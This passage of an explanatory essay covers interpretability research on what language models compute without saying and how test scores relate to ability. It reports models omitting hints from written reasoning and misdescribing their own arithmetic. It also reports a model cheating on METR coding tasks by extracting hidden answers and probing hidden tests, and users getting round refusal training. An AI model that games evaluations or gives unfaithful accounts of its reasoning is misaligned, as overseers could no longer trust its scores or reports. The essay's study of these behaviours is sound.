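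This reply is convincing about research on people. Scientists can't assume from the start that loops in the brain produce experience, but they can collect people's reports and find out which brain activity goes with them. Studies have found that an approximate measure of φ is low in coma, higher in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake. These findings are some evidence for integrated information theory. The possibility of an unfolded network that nobody has built doesn't cancel that evidence, just as the possibility of a disguised table doesn't cancel the evidence that a program provides.

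The reply is less helpful when somebody builds the unfolded robot. An examiner who suspects a disguised table can open the program and see whether it carries digits. She can also open the robot and confirm that it has no loops, but to decide whether a system without loops can be conscious, she has to extend a theory based on human brains to a machine with a very different structure. She can't check the result against the robot's reports, because it would make the same reports whether or not it was conscious. A defender of the theory might appeal instead to first-person experience, but Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reject that appeal in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. You may know from your own experience that you are conscious, but you can't learn from it which features of your brain are responsible.

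## What language models compute but do not say

Nobody can record everything that happens in a living brain, but researchers who have a copy of a language model can record every number it computes and change any of them while it runs. This makes it unusually easy to look for unexpressed thought, meaning anything the model works out, or any information it holds, that doesn't show in the text it produces. A model could have such thoughts without experiencing anything, and none of the experiments on them shows whether models have experiences.

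### From text to the next token

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds information to it, some of it drawn from the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the activations at the first layer contain little more than the identity of the token. By the last layer, the model can convert them directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

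A reader sees only the chosen tokens. The middle layers may compute something that helps determine the next token without appearing in it, or something that affects only a token much later in the text. They may also compute something that never affects the text.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked a model to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A person would probably think of a spider first, but a model might have learned to associate webs and legs with the number 8 without representing the animal, and it would give the same answer.

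### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers have two main methods for telling these possibilities apart. The first, a probe, reads information from activations. To build a probe for spiders, a researcher could record activations from many texts, label each text by whether it concerns a spider, and fit a weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for spider texts and low for the others. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about spiders. The second method is an intervention, in which the researcher changes activations while the model runs and observes the effect on the output.

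Gurnee and colleagues read the activations with their own method and found "spider" in the middle layers. They then replaced the part that represented "spider" with the corresponding part for "ant" and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Random damage might also have stopped the model from answering 8, but it would be very unlikely to produce 6.

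### Facts a model encodes but does not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for facts that models encode but don't state. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. An external scoring method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

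One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives scores from the model Gemma 2 9B for two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is right | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
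| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers supplied that answer and asked whether it was right, the model gave "True" a probability of 98 per cent, but it did the same for the wrong answer "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones.

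Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best external method, though the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent.

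Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions, so it had not simply learned these facts itself. But in the 9 per cent of cases, they had to add the right answer to the list by hand. The model was therefore like someone who can't think of an actor's name but picks it out when a friend reads a list of names aloud. That person knows the name in one familiar sense, and a test that relies on recall alone gives a false negative.

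A different behavioural test can correct part of this error. Asking the model whether a supplied answer is right uses only its outputs, and this method beat the other external methods in every comparison. The probe still did better than all three external methods Gekhman and colleagues tried, but somebody might find a better way of asking. Hidden knowledge gives only indirect support to premise 2 of the argument drawn from Hawkins, that thought can occur without affecting outputs, because a fact can be stored without being thought about, as when a sleeping person knows the capital of France.

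### Information that nothing uses

The main objection to probes is that they show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. You can often tell how hard a laptop's processor is working from the noise of its fan, but the laptop's programs don't use that noise. Similarly, a probe might detect the right answer from activations that play no part in producing the model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their study doesn't rule this out.

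*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used rhyming couplets to measure how serious the problem can be. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". Ma and Rui tested whether a model's activations already contain the second rhyme at the line break, before the model writes the second line. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others, in models from three families (Qwen, Gemma and Llama).

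In the largest model of each family, the probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words after it. In ordinary prose, however, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

Ma and Rui then ran each model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied the activations at its line break, and used them to replace those at the original line break. If the model were using the information there, its second line should switch to the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, whichever layer was changed, although the probes had worked well on both models.

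Changing the activations at the last word of the first line did alter the rhyme in those two models. When producing a rhyme, they apparently use the information at that word, not the copy of it at the line break. The experiment covered only five pairs of first lines, and Gemma's rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent across them, but that variation is too small to explain the contrast with the other models.

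An intervention therefore answers the objection when it changes the output in the predicted way. When the output does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may make up for the one that was altered. Ma and Rui ran into this problem in Gemma. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and changing any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. Changing five of them together, along the route from the rhyme word, switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, nearly as often as replacing everything at the line break.

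### Choosing the rhyme first

The experiments with couplets follow an earlier one at Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a second, more readable model that approximates its computations. The second model has 30 million features, units that often become active for a recognisable concept, such as a city or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced which features influenced which others to produce each token, then tested these findings by changing the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

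Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the line end in "habit" instead. It also changed words in the middle of the line, since a line about a habit needs different wording from one that compares hunger to a rabbit. Suppressing the feature anywhere other than the line break had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues then inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

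This is good evidence that the model chose a word before writing the line that leads to it, but weaker evidence about how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their examples as success cases.

Other researchers have found less planning with a stricter definition. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if a representation of a later word helps produce both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple sentences. For example, a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" where they would otherwise have written "a". In couplets, the models often represented a rhyme before writing it, but even large ones seldom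 planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* reports that a simpler intervention can change the rhyme in many models. This shows that researchers can steer the ending, but it is weaker evidence about whether the rest of the line prepares for it.

### A false account of a sum

Lindsey and colleagues also compared what Claude 3.5 Haiku computed with what it wrote about the computation. When given 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

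The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and many people explain it this way in the model's training text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition in a different way from how it learned to add. The model wasn't necessarily lying, because nothing in the experiment indicates that the circuits that produced the explanation had access to the method used to get the answer.

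An examiner who relied on the model's explanation would conclude that it works like the carrying program in the comparison of two adding programs. She might still discover her mistake from the model's answers. Forgetting to carry always makes an answer ten too small, but a system that combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate could also give answers that are ten too large, so its errors on hard sums might reveal that it wasn't carrying. But she would have to think of this second method before she could look for signs of it, and she would be unlikely to guess it from the model's explanation.

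### Written reasoning is an output too

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an output, even when a company hides it from users, because the model produces it one token at a time, as it produces everything else. It can leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it can look like a record of the thought behind it.

The text a model writes also contributes to its computation. Each token becomes part of the model's input, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of a model's internal activity and gave it school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer immediately. They conclude that the written steps replaced some of the computation the model would otherwise have had to do internally.

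In a 2025 paper, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured what the written steps omit. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The two reasoning models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, each mentioned the hint in fewer than half of these cases.

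Chen and colleagues discovered this with a behavioural test, comparing the models' answers to two versions of a question without looking inside the models. The experiment is a good reason to distrust what a model writes about its own reasoning, but it also shows that a model's answers can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out.

### Thinking about aquariums

The planned rhyme and the spider both eventually affect the text. A model that thinks about one thing while writing about another would be a closer parallel to the man lying in the dark. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tried to get Claude models to do this. He told them to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told them not to think about the word.

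To detect the word, Lindsey first recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. He then measured how closely the activations during the copying task matched the resulting pattern. In every model, the match was closer when he told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to. Even when he told it not to, the match was usually closer than for words he hadn't mentioned.

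The older Claude 3 models still showed the pattern in the final layer, which determines the next token. In Claude Opus 4.1, the match with the pattern rose in the middle layers but fell back to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, so the pattern had practically no effect on the sentence the model wrote. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a thought that doesn't affect the output.

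But Lindsey only read these activations and didn't change them, so the objection to probes applies. A pattern that matches "aquariums" might only reflect the word's presence in the instructions. Lindsey partly controlled for this with prompts that mentioned the word without asking for anything, such as "I often think about aquariums", and these produced a much smaller difference between the positive and negative versions. But Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can sometimes bring it into a model's activations almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it.

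Their own version of the task is more persuasive because it required calculation. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. Partway through the word "crookedly", the activations showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, and "seven" in layers after that. The last few layers showed the rest of "crookedly". Neither nine nor seven was in the instructions, so the model must have calculated them, but nothing in the copied sentence shows that it did.

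### Asking a model what it is thinking

Lindsey also tested whether models can report such states. He inserted the pattern for a word into a model's activations, told the model that somebody might have inserted a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report a thought and then name the right word. The report had to come before the word because the model could otherwise have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting, and reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an insertion. Inserting a pattern did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

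Several groups have reproduced the effect in models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model, and found that both often detected an insertion, with no false alarms in 80 trials where nothing was inserted. But the models often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". This suggests that they can sometimes detect a change without being able to identify it.

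*Latent Introspection* (2026), which reproduces the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, describes a further criticism, that models passing the test can't reliably distinguish an inserted pattern from a comparable change to the text they are reading. They may therefore be detecting that something is unusual without identifying the cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar suggestion, that the inserted pattern makes the ordinary text of the prompt look unusual. Neither account easily explains the trials in which a model names the right word, but both make it doubtful that the model detects its own state as such.

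Whether this counts as introspection matters little for premise 2. When a model names the right word, it could express the inserted state if asked, just as the silent reader could express their thoughts. When it fails, asking it is a poor way to find out what is in its activations.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues set out to find all the internal representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it ever does. Their reading method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect that activations have on later output. If h is the list of activations for a token at some layer, the lens gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

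scores = W × J × h

J is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change in h would change the final layer's activations, for this token and later ones. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into token scores. The researchers rescale the product of J and h before applying W. A high score for "orange" means that, on average across many contexts, activations like h make the model more likely to produce "orange" at some point.

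Averaging matters because, in a single text, almost anything in the activations might happen to lead to the word "orange". Averaging picks out representations that would lead to it in many contexts, and which the model could therefore use if somebody asked what it had in mind.

The lens is only a reading method, so Gurnee and colleagues tested it with interventions like the change from "spider" to "ant". In 50 questions that each involved an unspoken middle step, they swapped that step for another of the same kind. The answer changed to fit the new step in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This indicates that the model used the middle step to calculate the answer, rather than that the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for 6 and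 the swap simply inserted the answer.

A further test compared the words the lens can read with the rest of the information the activations contain about a concept. The researchers built a probe for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of words the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the probe, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from influencing the readable part, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 per cent of trials.

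The same study gives an example of a model representing information that it does not use for the task at hand. The model read a Spanish passage that never names its language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in both tasks, but the model relied on it only to answer the question.

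The lens shows only part of what a model computes without reporting it, and it can miss computation that affects every line of the output. For example, a model can continue a text and break each line at about the right width, which requires it to track line length. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping one number for another didn't move the line breaks. When researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer.

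Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether a model has subjective experience. *J-Space*, an article that explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model, adds that the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out. Nearly all the experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, so other researchers have yet to check most of the results. The lens also works only with single tokens, so it will miss concepts that need several.

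### Confirmed through outputs

Most of these findings rest on something the model eventually wrote. The evidence for "spider" is strong because the answer became 6 when the researchers replaced it with "ant", and the evidence for the planned rhyme is strong because changing it altered the line. Interventions confirm a thought by finding its effect on an output, so they can't confirm one that would never affect any output. Even the readings depend on outputs. Lindsey recognised "aquariums" from how activations look when a model is about to discuss aquariums, and the Jacobian lens defines a representation by what it tends to make the model write. Putnam's imaginary decoder had the same limitation.

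A researcher who swaps "spider" for "ant" changes the model's internal state and leaves the input unchanged, so the intervention is still not a behavioural test. In Block's terms, she is testing one of the model's capacities, whereas an examiner who could only type questions would learn only its dispositions.

The findings therefore count against a test that takes a model's words at face value. Such a test would miss facts that the model recognises but doesn't volunteer, and it would accept the false account of the sum. Asking a model afterwards whether it had thought of a spider would prove little, because it could work out from the question that a spider was the obvious animal. The findings are much weaker evidence that no behavioural test could detect such thoughts. Every representation that passed an intervention test affects the model's output in some circumstances, and better questions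 might reveal some of them, as the comparison of answers with and without a hint did.

The calculation the model did while copying the sentence is the best candidate for a thought that left no trace in the text. The model could probably have reported the result if the instructions had asked for it at the end of the sentence, so the calculation belongs with the silent reader's thoughts rather than the Weather Watchers'. A representation that no question could bring out would be a closer parallel to the Weather Watchers' thoughts, but researchers could only detect it inside the model, without being able to confirm by intervention that the model was using it.

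## What a test score says about an AI system's abilities

Few people who have to judge an AI system can inspect its activations. A company choosing a model, or a regulator worried about a dangerous one, usually has only a score, such as the percentage of test tasks the model completed. Konigsberg objects that such a score doesn't show which mechanism produced the answers. A more ordinary problem is that the score records what the model did on certain tasks under certain conditions, while the company and the regulator want to know what it can do.

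### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary man, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the ability. Similarly, the rats that Tolman and Honzik began rewarding with food partway through their experiment had learned the maze before they ran it quickly.

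Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, time and training to bring out a language model's abilities. A model may score higher if the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for the steps as well as the answer, or if the software splits the text into tokens differently. These changes don't alter the model's parameters, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that they reveal a competence the model already had, much as Gekhman and colleagues' probe revealed facts that never appeared in the models' answers.

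Extra training alters a model's parameters, so Harding and Sharadin say that, strictly, it produces a new model. But if a model succeeds after very little extra training, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability too. This gives a rough answer to a problem with Block's capacities, which was how to tell whether a change releases an ability or creates it. The less training a model needs, the more plausible it is that it already had the ability.

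### What it takes to have a capability

According to Harding and Sharadin, most AI researchers assume that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some conditions, which include the prompt and the software around the model. This definition handles the case of Kevin's dark room, but it counts some coincidences as abilities. For example, Kevin would count as able to spot forgeries if he sorted vases by wear in a collection where the forgeries happened to be the worn ones.

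BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that simple rules could largely explain its success, such as accepting any second sentence that shared enough words with the first. When they wrote examples where these rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, which they call "trying" for short. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X. On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of relevant questions whenever it tries. They do not claim that models have intentions.

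They also propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying. An evaluator makes one change to the question that should affect the answer and another that shouldn't. In the table, each model has just answered 57 when asked for 23 + 34. One is adding, another is obeying an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, and the third is obeying one to pick a random number between 50 and 60.

| What the model is doing | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 |
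|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Repeating 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Picking at random | 57 | 52 | 59 |

Only the adding model changes its answer when the numbers change and keeps it when only the wording changes. The answers of a model that never carried would also change with the numbers and not the wording. That model would count as trying to add, but would often fail.

This account doesn't require any particular process inside the model. The table program that stores all 10,000 two-digit sums would pass the test for trying and get every sum right, so it can add two-digit numbers in Harding and Sharadin's sense. They accept a similar result for Kevin, who would be able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. Their account therefore suits someone who wants to know what a system can do, but it leaves open whether the system thinks. They concede that their test can't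 distinguish real understanding from sensitivity to which words occur together if the two would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For such cases, they suggest looking inside the model.

The account explains refusals well. Developers train models on people's preferences to decline some requests, such as writing hate speech, but users have often found unusual prompts that get round this training. Harding and Sharadin say that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, and hardly affects whether it succeeds when it does. A model that refuses may still have the ability, like the unwilling prisoner who knows the answer and keeps quiet, so an evaluator who wants to measure the ability should discard the refusals and count successes among the remaining answers.

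If evaluators can discard answers, one who believes a model has an ability could dismiss every failure as a case of not trying. Harding and Sharadin reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to fix the test for trying in advance, and they note that the evidence is weaker when few attempts remain. A harder case is a model trained so well that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to the result.

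### Passes and failures

A pass and a failure on the same test can provide evidence of very different strength. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it. A model that lacks the ability passes the test 5 per cent of the time, through luck or a shortcut, while a model that has it passes 60 per cent of the time with the evaluator's prompts and tools. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50 to about 92 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 30 per cent.

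Among 200 such models, 100 have the ability and 60 of those pass, while 5 of the other 100 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 60/65 probability of having the ability, or about 0.92. The models that fail include 40 with the ability and 95 without it, so a model that fails has a 40/135 probability of having the ability, or about 0.30. The table also shows a case with better elicitation and one in which many of the test's answers have leaked into training data.

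| Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Probability of ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.09 |

If better elicitation raises a capable model's chance of passing a test from 60 to 95 per cent, a pass means about the same as before, but a failure becomes strong rather than weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. With poor elicitation, a capable model can fail because of an unclear prompt, a time limit or a refusal, while an incapable model still needs luck or a trick to pass. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) concludes that a model is weak at something only if it fails consistently across a group of similar questions, since a single question may be ambiguous or the marking software may have misread the answer.

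A failure can be more informative than a pass, as the last row shows. If half of the models without the ability pass because they have seen the answers, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability only to 0.66, while a failure still reduces it to 0.09. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate both how often models with the ability fail and how often models without it pass. Better prompts reduce only the first rate.

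Trying several methods of elicitation makes a failure more informative but a pass slightly less so. Suppose the evaluator uses three independent methods, each with the original rates of 60 and 5 per cent, and counts a success with any of them as a pass. If all three fail, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 0.07. But an incapable model now has three chances to pass by luck, and does so 14 per cent of the time, so the probability after a pass drops slightly, to 0.87. Harding and Sharadin's definition encourages this kind of search because it requires success in some set of conditions, which makes their demand for reliable success important. In practice the methods will seldom be independent. A model that refuses one prompt may well refuse the other two, and three failures would then provide little more evidence than one.

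### Behaviour without a theory

Some researchers would reject this calculation because they think people are too quick to see minds in machines, as Weizenbaum's secretary was with ELIZA. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds that critics such as Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus share the rule that behaviour is no evidence that a machine has a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think so. For Bender and Koller, that reason might be that the machine's words are connected to things in the world.

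Rushing shows that the rule has an absurd consequence when stated in terms of probability. He takes it to imply that passing a test does not, on its own, change the probability that a machine understands. But once we know whether the machine has the important feature, passing makes understanding more likely and failing makes it less likely.

| Result | Machines with the feature | Machines without it | Machines that understand |
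|---|---|---|---|
| 500 passed | 100, of which 90 understand | 400, of which 160 understand | 250 |
| 500 failed | 300, of which 210 understand | 200, of which 40 understand | 250 |

Half of the machines that passed understand, and so do half of those that failed, so a pass on its own is no evidence of understanding. Among machines whose words are connected to the world, 90 per cent of those that passed understand, compared with 70 per cent of those that failed. Among machines without this connection, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. The overall rates can be equal only if the connection is rarer among the machines that passed, where 20 per cent have it, than among those that failed, where 60 per cent do. Failing to answer questions would then be evidence that a machine has the connection. Rushing points out that even a dustbin's silence would count as evidence that it has the connection.

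This is a good argument against treating behaviour as worthless evidence without a theory. Rushing argues less convincingly that a weaker rule, which treats behaviour as very slight evidence, usually leads to the same trouble. Suppose one machine in 100 understands, and that machines that understand pass a test 80 per cent of the time, while the others pass 20 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability of understanding from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Someone who thinks understanding is this rare in machines can reasonably say that a single pass changes little, and this has no absurd consequences.

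Rushing recommends asking how each plausible theory of a system would explain its behaviour, and how likely each theory is. In the first Bayesian example, this means justifying the figure of 5 per cent. An evaluator should raise it if they suspect that the model has memorised the questions, and can lower it if they have just written new ones. He adds that surprising behaviour should also count against the theories that failed to predict it. A critic who said that no system could do a task without a certain kind of internal representation has to reconsider when a system without it does the task.

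### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. The model plays through a harness, which is software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

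In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form the testers can't read, and condenses long histories so they don't fill the available space.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
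| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

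The Provider Adapter gives the model no information about the games. It preserves what the model has already worked out, so it seems to release an ability the model already has. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the 99.9 per cent score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do, and the 62.7 per cent score is partly a false negative. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs, and describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In that case, it is harder to tell which abilities belong to the model alone.

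The lower score is also valid, but it measures something different. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface, and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with it. Deciding what to write down for a reader who will remember nothing else is itself a useful ability. Harding and Sharadin would object that identical conditions can handicap one model more than another, and that a fair comparison lets each model work in the conditions that suit it best. Their case is stronger if the aim is to compare models at their best, but someone who plans to run several companies' models through one piece of software will learn more from the Standard harness.

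Either comparison is better than mixing them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, so its improvement over Sol was very large, but much of the advertised gap came from the change of harness.

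The results with no reasoning effort are harder to explain. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, so keeping the private reasoning can't be the whole reason for the higher scores. In the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A model that does little private reasoning may put more of the information it needs into its visible notes, but ARC Prize doesn't test this.

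### When a model cheats

Another evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20, all from the same outputs. The research organisation METR tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. Its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

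In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to mark it.

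| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its score is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves out those four tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the four it could have solved honestly.

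Evaluators who count cheating as failure assume that the model couldn't have solved the task, while those who count it as success credit the model with the ability the task was meant to measure, when it actually showed skill at finding weaknesses in software. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would exclude these attempts because the outputs weren't directed at the intended task. That seems the right principle, but applying it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. If the model also tended to cheat on tasks it found hard, the remaining tasks would make it look more capable than it is.

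METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model probably wasn't far ahead of others at software and research tasks. A Bayesian would do much the same, because a test that can't distinguish between the possibilities should barely change an evaluator's beliefs. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

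The cheating is also a practical example of premise 3, that systems with the same outputs can differ in whether they think. A marking program that checks only the final result could give the same mark to a model that solved a problem and a model that stole the answer. But METR could also look at what the model submitted along the way, and OpenAI had given it access to the model's written reasoning. Those are outputs too, so METR could distinguish the two processes by recording more of the model's behaviour. Cheating that METR didn't detect would make even the lowest estimate too high.

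### Uneven abilities

An accurate test score can still mislead people about what else an AI system can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems combine abilities and weaknesses in patterns unfamiliar in people. A person who writes good computer programs can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph, but it is much less safe to assume this of an AI system that programs well.

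Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, but deny that anyone can turn it into a single score without making arbitrary choices. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in everyday vision, while system B scores 60 and 70. If mathematics counts twice as much as vision, A leads by 73 to 63. If vision counts twice as much, B leads by 67 to 52. Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence is similar, give more weight to simple environments, but someone who wants a machine to load a dishwasher has no reason to use that rule.

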